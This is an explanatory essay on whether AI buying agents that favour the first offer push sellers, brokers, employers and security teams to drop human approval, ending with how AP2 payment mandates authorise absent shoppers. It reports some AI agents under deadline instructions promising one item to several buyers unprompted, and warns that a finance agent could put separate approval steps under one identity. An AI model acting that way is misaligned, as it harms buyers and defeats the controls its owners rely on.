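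| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The preference for the first proposal was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. The model chose the first proposal 60% of the time, 4.5 times as often as the third (13.3%).

The percentages in the table are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 purchases per model. Results this lopsided are very unlikely to be due to chance, but 15 purchases are too few to distinguish a tenfold advantage from a thirtyfold one.

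It is also unclear how much the habit harmed customers. In another test, Bansal and colleagues changed the order in which the directory listed three identical businesses, and the leading models chose each about equally often. If the businesses in the proposal test were identical too, an agent lost nothing by taking the first offer. But in a different experiment, when the directory returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4, 44% with GPT-5 (set to limited reasoning) and 4% with GPT-4o. Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses, received poor proposals early, and accepted them.

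### What a slow seller would lose

Suppose the bracket supplier competes with two equally good rivals for a buyer that behaves like GPT-4.1 in its mildest case. The supplier wins 60% of the time if its quote arrives first and 13.3% if it arrives last. With the other figures from the original example, the supplier earns $12.00 per quote if it sends the quote without review and arrives first, and about $2.27 if a manager approves the quote and it arrives last.

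If all three suppliers review their quotes and take equally long, each wins a third of the orders and earns about $8.67 a quote. If all three stop reviewing, each still wins a third but earns only $6.67, because more mistakes get through. Yet any one of them gains by dropping review alone, and a supplier that keeps it after the others have stopped does worst of all. Trading firms buy faster equipment because they face the same prisoner's dilemma.

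Costlier errors justify having a manager review quotes only if the buyer sometimes accepts a late one. With GPT-4.1's percentages, review pays once an error costs more than about $1,890. With Claude Sonnet 4.5's, review never pays, and if an error costs more than $2,000, the supplier loses money with or without it. A buying agent that strongly enough prefers the first offer can therefore make a steel bracket market favor speed as a stock exchange does, even though no rule gives priority to the earliest order.

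The simulation shows this incentive but not whether firms would respond to it by removing human reviewers, because the simulated businesses had none. The proposal test measured the order in which offers arrived, not the time between them. A seller that takes an hour loses the sale only if the buyer's agent pays someone else during that hour.

### Can a buying agent learn to wait?

The customer's own agent imposed the penalty for slowness. The customer could in principle remove it by telling the agent to collect three proposals, or wait until six o'clock, before paying. A marketplace could impose the same wait on every buyer.

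The models in Microsoft's study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. The closest thing to a replication on 2026 models tests listing order, not arrival time. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) asked 28 models to book one hotel from sets of two or three real New York hotels. Each model saw every set twice, with the options in a different order. Five small or older models took the first hotel listed 88–100% of the time. The other 23, including GPT-5.4, chose mostly by the hotels' features, though they valued quality differently. On the two-hotel tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and the much smaller Phi-4 Mini at $393.

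Capable models can therefore compare offers that they see together. In Microsoft's study, too, the leading models showed little preference for businesses at the top of the directory, but they bought from whoever replied first. This suggests using ordinary software to hold proposals until a deadline and then show them to the agent all at once, rather than relying on the model to wait. A sales manager would then have until the deadline to approve a quote.

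Instructions can also change how agents bargain. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts, each between two AI agents. The agents took an average of 2.98 rounds to agree, compared with the 1.25 predicted by the benchmark economic theory. Each agent's instructions stated how much it would lose from delay, and differences in this setting accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the two sides split the gains. The study shows that a user can set an agent's patience in bargaining, but it doesn't show that a patient agent would wait for a slower seller, because each agent had only one counterparty.

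*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI agents choose among buyers. Each agent had one item to sell, three possible buyers with secret budgets, and seven messages to divide among them. All three buyers opened with similar low offers. GPT-5.1 with extended reasoning contacted nearly all of them, but only 38% of its sales went to the buyer with the largest budget, compared with the 33% expected from choosing at random. General-purpose models tended to settle for an early high bid instead of finding out who would pay more.

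The researchers then trained a much smaller model by rewarding it for profit. It made 99.5% of its sales to the buyer with the largest budget. In a harder test with five unfamiliar buyers, that share was about 71%, compared with 47% for GPT-5.1. The trained model completed fewer sales in this test (71% of attempts, compared with 95% for GPT-5.1) but earned more overall because it held out for better prices. All the buyers made their opening offers at the same time, so this test didn't measure the effect of response speed either. It shows that training can change an agent's tendency to settle early, and that owners who care about profit have a reason to change it.

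### Asking many sellers at once

An AI agent can also negotiate with many suppliers at once, which makes it practical to wait for several replies. *Parallelism or Concession?* (Xu and Zhu, 2026) models a buyer that needs one item by a deadline and has time for only one round of negotiation. The buyer contacts several sellers at once, gives its agents the same maximum price, and keeps at most one of the deals they reach. A seller that agrees at the end of the round is as useful to the buyer as one that agrees at the start.

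If each of m sellers accepts the maximum price with probability q, the chance that at least one does is

S = 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

Suppose sellers' lowest acceptable prices are spread evenly between $90 and $110. A buyer offering $96 has a 30% chance of a deal if it asks one seller and an 83% chance if it asks five. To have an 83% chance with just one seller, it would have to offer about $106.60. Xu and Zhu prove that, under certain conditions, as a buyer contacts more sellers, the best price to offer each one falls or stays the same.

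The drawback is that several sellers may accept. In this example, two or more accept 47% of the time, and the expected number of surplus acceptances is mq − S, or 0.67. The buyer then has to cancel deals, which may damage its reputation or be impossible if the sellers' acceptances are binding. Xu and Zhu's buyer weighs the harm from canceling and the cost of running each negotiation against the better price. Xu and Zhu tested the method with calculations and simulated orders, not with live AI agents.

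Buyers of this kind wait until the end of the round, so a seller that keeps human approval loses nothing if its manager can answer in time. But if every buyer asks more suppliers, each supplier has to prepare more quotes for the same number of orders. In the bracket example with patient buyers, review saves $12 for each order won and costs $2 for each quote sent, so it pays only if the supplier wins more than one quote in six. If buyers' agents routinely ask seven equally good suppliers, each supplier wins one quote in seven on average, and review costs more than it saves.

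The supplier could avoid this by having the manager review a quote only after a buyer picks it, but before it becomes binding. The manager would then read one quote per order, and review would again be worth six times its cost. Buyers would have to accept that a chosen quote sometimes falls through, which is less of a problem for a buying agent that already has other offers.

### Agents with a deadline

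An agent's own user can also put it under time pressure. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulated second-hand markets in *BazaarBench*, in which 100 AI agents bought and sold goods for 30 days. They then copied each market and ran the copies for another week, with one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, controlling 20 of the agents. In some copies, those 20 agents had instructions to make at least three sales within five days and two purchases within three days.

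With these targets, the tested agents agreed to 1,921 deals, compared with 1,457 under ordinary instructions. Although nobody had told them to break the rules, they also tried to promise one item to several buyers 107 times, up from 71, and completed such a sale 95 times, up from 58. Still, only 12% of the agents met both targets, compared with 7% of those without the deadline instructions.

Much of the increase in double promises comes from the larger number of deals. There were about 4.9 attempted double promises per 100 deals under ordinary instructions and 5.6 under deadlines. But a seller handling more deals needs a lower rate, not a higher one, because there is less time to find and correct each mistake. In the break-even condition, a higher error rate increases the benefit of review, but a tight deadline increases the loss from the delay.

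Human review would be a poor way to stop sellers from promising the same item twice. The simulated marketplace didn't reserve an item when its seller accepted an offer. A program that did so could prevent most of these double promises immediately, without anyone reading the deals. A person would be more useful for judging what the records don't show, such as whether the owner wants to sell the item.

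### Real goods and no approval

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real possessions. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees, each for less than ten minutes, about what they wanted to buy and sell. AI agents then traded for them on Slack, with a budget of $100 each. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met afterwards to exchange the goods. The agents didn't consult anyone during the negotiations or ask for approval of a deal. Anthropic said it didn't think people should deploy agents this way in the real world.

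Responding quickly gave agents no advantage here, because the system chose at random which agent took each turn. The employees had given up approval because the experiment required it, not because other traders were too quick. One employee ended up with a snowboard identical to one he already owned, a mistake he would probably have caught if his agent had asked him first.

Other losses would have been much harder to notice. Anthropic also ran three versions of the market whose deals didn't count, and in two of them it randomly gave some people a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. Yet participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair,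 and 11 of the 28 who could compare results from both preferred Haiku's.

If these people had been approving deals, they would probably have let most of the worse ones through, even with plenty of time, because they had no easy way to know what a better agent could have achieved. Liang and Xu found that capability alone doesn't determine who gets the better terms when agents come from different companies. The most capable Qwen model in their study was the weakest seller against other companies' leading models. A user therefore can't rely on a model's general reputation to judge its deals.

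### How long does a person take to approve?

Bansal and colleagues recommend keeping people involved in high-stakes transactions, and Microsoft said it planned to study markets with human approval. A direct test would delay one business's proposals by the time its manager takes to read them, then count the lost orders. *AllPath* (Zhang and Li, 2026), a study of an AI agent trading shares at live market prices with practice money, comes closest to measuring that reading time.

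Every night the agent reviewed its trades and could propose changes to its own strategy. For two and a half weeks, the agent's operator, who was also the paper's first author, had to approve each change. Decisions on six proposals took a median of 8.8 hours and ranged from 11 minutes to more than three days. For the next five weeks, changes took effect without approval, 56 of them within about two minutes each.

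Much of the 8.8 hours was probably sleep, since the agent made its proposals after the market had closed. A sales manager would usually answer faster during the working day, but a buyer's agent may well ask for a quote at midnight. A supplier that waits for its manager to wake up can still compete if the buyer's agent waits until noon to choose, but it will lose the order to a faster supplier if the agent accepts the first adequate offer.

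The operator's delay brought some benefit. The operator rejected two of the six proposals because of a disagreement with the agent's view of semiconductor shares, although both had passed every automated check. After approval ended, the operator removed 11 of the 19 trading rules the agent had added by itself, typically about eight days after they took effect. No counterparty had been waiting for an answer to any of the proposals. Zhang and Li cite the overnight delay as part of the reason for trying the system without approval.

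## Have firms dropped human approval because the other side sped up?

Simulated markets show that buying agents can reward speed, but they don't show how real firms respond. Judging each real case requires knowing what sped up, what a person did before, which part of that work disappeared, and what the firm hoped to gain. Freight brokers, large buyers, employers and computer security teams have all handed work to software that acts much faster than their staff, but for different reasons.

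### Freight quotes in 32 seconds

A freight broker finds trucks for shippers, the companies that have goods to move. A shipper can agree prices in advance under a contract, or ask for a price on a single load in the spot market. C.H. Robinson, a large broker based in Minnesota, handles about 37 million contract and spot shipments a year.

In May 2024, C.H. Robinson (2024) announced that software built on a language model was answering some of the 11,000 emails the company received each business day asking for truckload prices. The software handled about 2,000 requests a day and took an average of 2 minutes 13 seconds. By October, it was sending 2,600 quotes a day and taking 32 seconds, according to C.H. Robinson (2024). In Fortune's *AI is handling 100% of C.H. Robinson's customer quotes* (2026), chief executive Dave Bozeman says that employees used to answer only about 60% of requests, in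 up to 20 minutes. An AI agent now answers all of them in 31 seconds.

Accounts of the old response times differ. In McKinsey's *The Exchange*, Bozeman put them at 15 to 30 minutes, while FreightWaves' *C.H. Robinson has weak quarter as expected, but productivity rises* gives about five minutes for generating a quote early in the project. The shorter figure may exclude the time a request waited for someone to open it. Waiting was the main problem with emailed orders. According to FreightWaves' *C.H. Robinson delivers on AI, but investors still skeptical* (2025), an order could sit in a queue for up to four hours before an employee reached it, and software now accepts it in under 90 seconds.

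At five minutes each, answering 11,000 requests a day would take about 917 hours, or the full working day of 115 people, so this is a problem of volume. A request that nobody answers is a lost order, so some of the benefit of automation must come from answering the other 40% of requests. That benefit would have appeared even if the replies had taken 20 minutes.

C.H. Robinson also gave up less human judgment than the change in speed suggests. Mark Albrecht, its vice president for AI, said in the May 2024 announcement that customers had been waiting for a person "just to pass along a quote" from the company's pricing software. That person might have noticed an absurd price, but doesn't seem to have been responsible for approving prices. Customers who used the company's website or had connected their own shipping software could already get a price instantly.

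People now work before and after the quote goes out. In slides from May 2026, C.H. Robinson (2026) describes an account team that sets the pricing strategy, an agent that sends the quotes, and feedback from the team to improve later quotes. The company labels this feedback "Human in the Loop", but it is closer to what is usually called a human on the loop, because the customer already has the price by the time the team gives feedback.

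### Did the shippers speed up?

C.H. Robinson describes its typical customer as a busy warehouse manager who finds it easier to write an email than to log in to a website. That customer is not a machine-speed counterparty, but may still be in a hurry because only so many trucks work a given route on a given day. According to MIT research the company cites, shippers who reach the spot market late can pay 23% to 35% extra.

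Some brokers say they win orders by responding faster. *Teknowlogi uses AI to automate email quote requests* describes GLT Logistics, a broker whose 20 employees used to take up to an hour to process a quote. With software from Tai, quotes took a couple of minutes, and the broker processed nearly 15,000 in two months. Its chief information officer, Camilo Vásquez, said that brokers often win loads because they respond first. This is direct testimony that slow firms lose deals, but it comes from a satisfied customer in an article about the product.

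The pressure on brokers therefore seems to come more from rival brokers and a limited supply of trucks than from shippers' software. The timing also fits the claim poorly, because brokers were automating their email in 2023 and 2024, when the people writing to them were still typing their own messages. In September 2026, Loadsmart (2026) launched AI agents that do freight work inside shippers' own systems, backed by human freight operators. If such agents start booking the first acceptable quote, as the buying agents did in Microsoft's simulation, freight could start to resemble the strict form of the claim, several years after brokers stopped having people send the quotes.

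Labor cost is an equally good explanation for what C.H. Robinson did. FreightWaves' *At C.H. Robinson, improved profitability, productivity and a lot fewer workers* reports that headcount fell from 15,577 in the third quarter of 2023 to an average of 12,858 in the second quarter of 2025, while revenue stayed roughly flat. The chief financial officer, Damon Lee, spoke of "further decoupling of head count from volume". In C.H. Robinson's *CHRW Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Lee said that average headcount had fallen another 12.3% in a year. Bozeman said on the same call that the company had no headcount target but had left some entry-level jobs unfilled through normal staff turnover.

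Executives gave speed as a reason too. According to an account of the project published by Microsoft, which supplied the AI service, quick quotes help to "retain business that might have been lost due to delays". C.H. Robinson has also gained market share. In the first quarter of 2026, its North American volume was flat while an industry index fell by 6.2%. It was the twelfth quarter in a row in which the company had outgrown the market. But over those three years, the company also changed how it set prices, cut its costs and went after particular industries. To separate the effect of speed from these changes, the company would have to compare how often customers accepted similar quotes that arrived after 30 seconds and after 20 minutes.

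Rivals appear to be following. Michael Castagnetto, who runs the North American trucking business, told analysts that plenty of companies were offering such technology to smaller brokers. FleetOwner's *Descartes launches spot-rate solution to speed freight forwarding quotes* (2026) describes a product for freight forwarders, which arrange international shipments. The product quotes in 30 seconds and includes controls on the profit margin. Drumkit, another software seller, warns brokers that if they take 15 minutes to quote, they are losing freight they never knew they could have won. Drumkit has a commercial interest in this claim, which is hard for brokers to check because it concerns losses they don't see.

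Most of C.H. Robinson's truckload business doesn't depend on a fast quote. About 70% of its truckload volume in early 2026 came from contracts, up from 65% a year earlier. Shippers award many of these contracts in bidding rounds that run through the autumn and winter, and Castagnetto said his staff discussed price changes with customers when costs rose. But in October 2026 the company extended its AI agents to international freight. *C.H. Robinson launches AI agents to reduce global freight delays* (The STAT Trade Times, 2026) reports that the agents cut the time to quote international shipments from days to minutes. If international customers had accepted waits of days, it is harder to believe they would all have left over another 20 minutes of human review.

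### How quickly do sales enquiries go cold?

The belief that the first firm to respond wins the sale is older than AI agents. People often trace it to *The Short Life of Online Sales Leads* (Oldroyd, McElheran and Elkington, 2011), a Harvard Business Review article about what happens after a potential customer fills in a form on a company's website.

In the first of the research's two parts, the researchers sent test enquiries to 2,241 American companies and timed the replies. According to a summary by Fronetics, a marketing agency, 37% of the companies responded within an hour and 24% took more than a day. MediaPost's *Customer Leads Can't Wait Forever* (2011) reported that another 23% never responded. That leaves about 16% that took between an hour and a day.

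The second part used records of 1.25 million real enquiries. Companies that tried to contact a customer within an hour were nearly seven times as likely to "qualify" the lead as those that waited even an hour longer, and 60 times as likely as those that waited a day or more. Qualifying a lead means establishing that there is a serious prospect of a sale. The 2,241 companies were the subjects of the separate test, although Digital Applied (2026) and others describe the 1.25 million enquiries as coming from them.

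If an hour's delay really reduced orders this much, that would be enough for many firms to drop human approval. With review, the bracket supplier's chance of winning would fall from 30% to about 4.3%, and it would lose about 63 cents per quote instead of earning $6.00.

But the records can't show that the delay caused the difference. Companies that reply within an hour may also have more staff, better products or customers who are readier to buy. Within a company, salespeople choose whom to call first. *The sales lead black hole*, by Sabnis, Chatterjee and colleagues, reports that salespeople never pursue 70% of leads from marketing departments, and that the time they spend on such leads depends partly on how the company screens them beforehand. If they call the most promising customers at once and leave the doubtful ones until the next day, prompt calls will succeed more often even if speed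 makes no difference. A proper test would assign enquiries at random to an immediate or a delayed reply.

Later statistics add less evidence than their number suggests. Digital Applied notes that many of the cited studies restate one 2007 data set. That data came from customers of InsideSales, which sold sales software, not from a randomized trial.

Some of the effect is probably real, since a person who has just filled in a form is likely to be at a desk and thinking about the purchase. But the study provides little evidence about human approval, because the customers were people, a prompt reply meant a phone call from another person, and an hour gives a manager plenty of time for a three-minute price check. Something other than careful review presumably delayed the companies that took more than a day.

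The test enquiries are also hard to reconcile with the idea that competition quickly eliminates slow firms. 63% of companies failed to reply within an hour, which is odd if doing so gives anything like a sevenfold advantage. Either the advantage is much smaller than it looks, or firms can lose business to delay for years without noticing or fixing it.

### Suppliers who took 11 days

At Walmart, the counterparty clearly did become software. The retailer has more than 100,000 suppliers, too many for its buyers to negotiate with individually, so some had standard terms that nobody had discussed. In 2021 it tested Pactum's negotiating software on 89 suppliers in Canada. Remko Van Hoek and colleagues described the trial in Harvard Business Review the following year. The software reached agreement with 64% of the suppliers and saved Walmart an average of 1.5%.

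Walmart used software to negotiate better terms with existing suppliers one at a time, and an agreement took 11 days on average. Software can reply in seconds, so the suppliers presumably took most of that time. They could still think, ask a colleague or put the matter off until next week, because the software didn't require a quick reply and a rival couldn't take the deal by answering sooner.

Walmart's managers decided beforehand what the software could offer. They stopped approving each concession, but Walmart had not previously negotiated with many of these suppliers. It used the software because it had many contracts too small to justify the cost of a buyer's time, not because of the suppliers' speed.

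### Too many job applications

Job applicants have sped up more than almost any other counterparty. With AI, a person can write a tailored application in a minute or have an agent send hundreds. The New York Times reported in June 2025 that applications on LinkedIn had risen by more than 45% in a year, to an average of 11,000 a minute. One recruiter in Utah received over 1,200 applications for a remote job within days and was still working through them three months later.

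At three minutes each, those applications would take 60 hours to read. The pressure on recruiters comes from volume alone, since no applicant withdraws because an employer fails to reply in 30 seconds. An employer could still have people read the applications by hiring more recruiters, closing the advertisement after 200 applications, or limiting how many jobs one person may apply for.

Employers had also handed much of the first reading of applications to software before AI could write a decent cover letter. *Hidden Workers*, a 2021 report from Harvard Business School and Accenture, found that more than 90% of the employers it surveyed used software to filter or rank candidates. AI-written applications may have made employers rely on this software more, but they can't have been why employers first adopted it.

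Employers stopped having a person look at every application, but people usually still interview the candidates who get through and decide whom to hire. If the software wrongly rejects a good candidate, the candidate bears most of the loss. Employers therefore have the same weak incentive to pay for careful review that Cigna had when its doctors denied claims in batches.

### Isolating a computer before an analyst looks

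Computer security comes closest to fitting the claim. An intruder who gets into one computer on a company's network usually tries to reach others. CrowdStrike, a security company, calls the time this takes "breakout time". Its 2025 *Global Threat Report* put the average for criminal intruders at 48 minutes in 2024, down from 62 the year before, and the fastest at 51 seconds.

Traditionally, security software raised an alert, and an analyst investigated and decided whether to cut the affected computer off from the network. Many security products can now do this automatically. Microsoft's Defender, for example, can isolate a computer or suspend a user's account when it detects an attack with high confidence, and staff can reverse the action afterwards. In this case, a company does remove prior approval and gives speed as the reason.

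An average of 48 minutes would still leave time for an analyst who is awake and has no other alerts to read. A company that automates to avoid paying for a night shift is cutting costs. But hiring more analysts wouldn't let a company reliably read and judge an alert in 51 seconds, and it can't know in advance which intruder will be that quick.

The two mistakes also have very different costs. Suppose wrongly isolating a laptop costs $200 in lost work, and waiting an hour for an analyst would let a real intruder do an extra $250,000 of damage on average. Isolating the laptop at once is then worthwhile if the chance that the alert is real exceeds 200/250,200, or about one in 1,250. For a server that runs a factory, where a mistaken shutdown might cost $100,000, the chance would have to exceed 100,000/350,000, or about 29%. A company could sensibly let software isolate laptops and have a person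 decide about the factory server.

In security, as in missile defense, the opponent gains from the defender's delay, and competition between firms plays little part. A company stops asking an analyst first because waiting would let the intruder do more damage, and it would stop even if every rival still asked. Security therefore supports the idea that a fast counterparty can force people out of a decision, but not that firms which keep human approval lose customers to firms that don't. In freight, by contrast, brokers do seem to compete on speed, but mostly for customers who work at human speed, and with prices that people had often not been approving anyway.

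### How fast is approval disappearing?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that AI will keep improving quickly and will transform society, but argue that human and organizational change will limit the pace of its effects more than progress in capabilities will. The argument goes back to *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet.

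If they are right, a firm that keeps human approval has less to fear for now, because few of its rivals will have reorganized to work without it. But their argument is about how quickly firms will change, and gives no reason to think that approval will survive in the end. Kapoor and colleagues also criticize people who treat today's organizations as fixed, and say that finding a bottleneck, such as the years that clinical trials take, should lead people to work out how to improve it.

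The post announces a new research organization and sets out its views, so it is not evidence that change is slow. Some evidence comes from C.H. Robinson, which writes its own software and presents itself as a leader in the field. Its strategy chief, Arun Rajan, said in April 2026, more than two years after the first automated quotes, that the company had automated "only a fraction of the hundreds of processes" between a quote and the final payment. He also described AI agents as unpredictable enough to need continuing human oversight.

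Financial firms outside trading have also moved cautiously. Maik Taro Wehmeyer, whose company Taktile sells decision software to banks and insurers, says in *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?* (Mills, 2026) that these firms often start agents on a narrow group of simple cases. They let more cases through automatically as the agent proves accurate, but still send unusual ones to a person. On this account, firms reduce human approval as they gain confidence in the software, whether or not a customer is in a hurry.

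Companies commonly have one employee add a supplier to their records, another approve its invoice and a third release the payment, so that no one person can pay a fictitious supplier. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that an agent with access to all of these steps could put all three under one identity. In Pape's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (2026), two industry leaders said that banks had not designed their fraud and identity checks for software acting as the customer. A company's own accountants, or its bank, may therefore not let its agent pay in seconds.

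Wehmeyer also describes how firms could remove too much human approval without outside pressure. Managers can easily track the share of cases that software handles alone, and they can push it up while the system approves bad loans or pays claims it should have refused. He suggests also tracking how often people correct the agent, which shows where its mistakes are, as long as reviewers can see enough of its reasoning to disagree with it.

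## How can a person authorize a purchase without being there?

An AI agent can answer a seller in seconds and still have a person's approval if the person gave it beforehand. Trading firms and advertisers give approval in advance by setting limits in their own software. A shopper's agent deals with shops and banks, which can't inspect the limits a shopper has set and want evidence that the shopper agreed to pay.

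When shoppers pay by card online, they show that they approve the purchase by looking at the order, pressing "buy", and sometimes confirming the payment in a banking app. If an agent places the order, the shop can't tell whether the shopper wanted the item, the agent misunderstood, or a thief has taken over the agent. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that shops, card networks and banks don't routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorized.

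Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 to supply that information. AP2 is an open standard built around mandates, which are signed digital records of what a user has authorized an agent to buy and pay for. The shop receives a checkout mandate covering the goods, and the companies that handle the payment receive a payment mandate covering the money. The user approves the final order in a human-present purchase, but in a human-not-present purchase the user approves limits in advance and the agent approves the final order.

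### Buying shoes with the shopper present

The sample purchase in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* is a pair of limited-edition gold sneakers for $199. Suppose a shopper wants them, and the shop will release 50 pairs this week without saying when. AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out what happens if the shopper is present:

1. The agent puts the sneakers in a cart. The shop returns a checkout, which lists the items and the total, and signs it digitally to show that it will fill the order.
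2. The agent chooses a card from the shopper's credential provider, such as a digital wallet, and drafts the two mandates.
3. A "trusted surface", a screen that the AI model doesn't control, shows the shopper the order and the payment.
4. The shopper approves, for instance with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates. Each contains a code calculated from the exact checkout, so if anyone changes the price or the size, the codes no longer match.
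5. The credential provider checks the payment mandate, sometimes with the card network, and issues a token that can pay for this order.
6. The shop checks the checkout mandate against its own order, its payment processor checks the payment, and both return signed receipts.

The third and fourth steps form a human checkpoint. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, treats the agent as a potential attacker. It therefore requires the trusted surface to run on software without a language model, and all the checks to follow fixed rules. A manipulated agent could still put the wrong shoes in the cart, but the shopper could see them before paying.

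If the shop releases the sneakers at 3 a.m. on Wednesday and sells out in four minutes, the agent can have the order ready in time, but a sleeping shopper can't approve it.

### Buying the same shoes while the shopper sleeps

To avoid missing the sneakers, the shopper can sign "open" mandates on Monday evening that set limits instead of specifying a final order. AP2's sample allows one pair of a specific model and size, from one named shop, for at most $200. The sample mandates expire after an hour. AP2 recommends the shortest period in which the agent can do the job, so the shopper's mandates would expire at the end of the week. The open mandates also name the agent's cryptographic key, so another program that copied them couldn't use them.

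When the sneakers appear on Wednesday, the agent gets a signed checkout for $199. It prepares "closed" mandates for that exact order, signs them with its own key, and sends them with the open ones. The shop checks the item and quantity against what the shopper signed, and the credential provider checks the price, all without the shopper present.

If the shop adds $9 for delivery, the total of $208 exceeds the shopper's limit and the purchase fails. The shop or the credential provider can then return an error requesting the shopper's approval of the final order, but by morning the sneakers will be gone. A limit of $215 would have let the purchase go through, but it would also have let the agent pay $215 for sneakers that cost $199 elsewhere. A shopper who leaves room for unexpected charges also gives the agent more room to overspend.

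Approving a purchase in advance avoids most of the harm from delay, so in the break-even condition, the chance of completing the deal with review, w₁, rises almost to w₀, the chance without it. The catch rate probably falls, because on Monday the shopper can correct a bad limit but can't yet see a problem with Wednesday's order.

AP2 does less for a seller that wants human approval, because the seller has to sign every checkout before an agent can pay. If the bracket supplier's manager must approve each quote before the supplier signs it, the buyer's agent has to wait, however much authority the buyer has given it.

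### From version 0.1 to version 0.2

The first version of AP2 described both kinds of purchase but supported only the human-present kind. Its roadmap planned support for the other kind in version 1.x, but that support came sooner. Google released it in version 0.2 on 28 April 2026, seven months after the launch, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*.

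In version 0.1 of the design, an absent shopper would have signed an "intent mandate" containing the agent's understanding of the request in ordinary language. One example asked for two tickets to a concert in Las Vegas, as close to the stage as possible, on a budget of $1,000. The shop received this mandate and judged whether it could satisfy the request, so it also learned how much the customer was willing to pay. Version 0.2 instead uses limits that software can test, and puts the price ceiling in the payment mandate, which the shop doesn't normally need to see. A shop that processes its own payments might still see it.

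Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* gives limited-run tickets as an example of why people need human-not-present payments, which an agent makes while the buyer is away. Slow buyers lose out to faster ones, but the seller gets the same money from either and has no reason to prefer the fast ones. If every buyer sends an agent, the average buyer is no more likely to get a ticket than when everyone bought by hand, though anyone who still insists on approving the order will probably miss out. The documentation for Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) also gives the example of buying shoes once their price drops below $100. A discount like that often lasts for hours or days, so the agent could usually message the shopper and wait for an answer, and a shopper who gives up final approval does so for convenience.

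Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys, to keep the standard independent of any one platform. Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, which it had developed with Google. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, describes AP2 as how companies coordinate around what a user has authorized, and Verifiable Intent as how they prove it to one another. Two of the alliance's working groups are now developing the standards. Kaushik worries that without shared standards, separate payment schemes would record consent in incompatible ways.

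### How do the rival schemes compare?

Mastercard sells a simpler form of advance approval. In September 2026 it introduced a virtual card that an agent can use without asking the cardholder before each purchase (Sataua, 2026, *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*). The cardholder can cap the spending, restrict it to certain retailers, or require approval before checkout. Visa was still deploying a similar product, Visa Intelligent Commerce, at the time.

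OpenAI and the payments company Stripe created the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) for purchases inside ChatGPT, where the shopper confirmed each order. OpenAI launched the ChatGPT checkout in September 2025 and closed it within six months, citing a lack of flexibility, according to Activant Capital's *Agentic Commerce* (2026). ChatGPT went back to sending shoppers to retailers' own sites.

The x402 protocol, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase launched in May 2025, is mainly for programs that buy data or computing from other programs. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) describes how it works. An agent asks a server for something, and the server replies with a price and a payment address. The agent's wallet signs the payment, usually in a stablecoin (a digital currency tied to the dollar), and the server sends the data. The agent needs no account, and nobody approves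 the purchase.

These schemes overlap more than they compete. AP2 records what the user allowed, x402 moves the money, and AP2's documentation includes a sample that combines them. Mastercard has built its Agent Pay tools on x402, which can carry card payments as well as stablecoins (Roberts, 2026, *AI agents are shopping like never before*). EMVCo, the card industry's standards body, is developing a way for companies to register and look up what a consumer authorized, before and after a payment.

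### What does the signature prove?

If the cryptography works, a signed mandate shows that whoever controlled the signing key accepted certain limits, and that nobody has changed them since. The key holder may not have been the shopper. AP2 lets the company that runs the agent provide the trusted surface and sign with its own key, if shops and credential providers trust it. The signature then shows only that the company vouches for the shopper's consent. In AP2's sample mandates, the key is labeled as an agent provider's.

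A signature also doesn't show that the shopper read the limits. The agent drafts them, so if it has misunderstood the request, the trusted surface will display the wrong limits, and the shopper has to notice the mistake. The shopper may well miss it, as most of Anthropic's testers missed the planted commands. One mandate for a week's shopping is probably easier to read carefully than 50 separate approvals, but an agent that asks for a new mandate every hour would bring back approval fatigue.

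Vague requests are harder to turn into limits. Version 0.2 limits goods by product code. In one of AP2's examples, the shopper accepts either red or blue shoes, plus one particular pair of socks. An order fails if it includes both pairs of shoes or leaves out the socks. Software can check this exactly, but it can't check "close to the stage" or "a nice hotel" that way. The agent could list every acceptable seat, or companies could add a new type of limit to AP2 if they specify how software should test it. Otherwise, the agent has to use its own judgment within the limits the shopper set.

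Even precise limits can't cover what the shopper didn't foresee. Between Monday and Wednesday, the shopper might receive the same sneakers as a gift or read that the soles fall off, and the order would still pass every check. Likewise, the Anthropic employee whose agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he owned could well have signed a mandate for a snowboard at that price. An earlier expiry date leaves less time for circumstances to change but makes the shopper more likely to miss the sale.

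### Many small purchases

An agent can also waste money in payments that are individually too small to matter. AP2's *Payment Mandate* specification lets the user limit how often and how many times in all an agent may reuse a mandate, and set a total budget. The software that checks a payment adds it to everything the agent has already spent under the mandate, and rejects the payment if the sum exceeds the budget.

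The count and the budget are both optional. Suppose a user allows payments of up to $20 "on demand" and sets neither. An agent making ten purchases a day could spend up to $6,000 in a month without exceeding the $20 limit on any of them. With a budget of $200, the agent would have to stop after ten $20 purchases.

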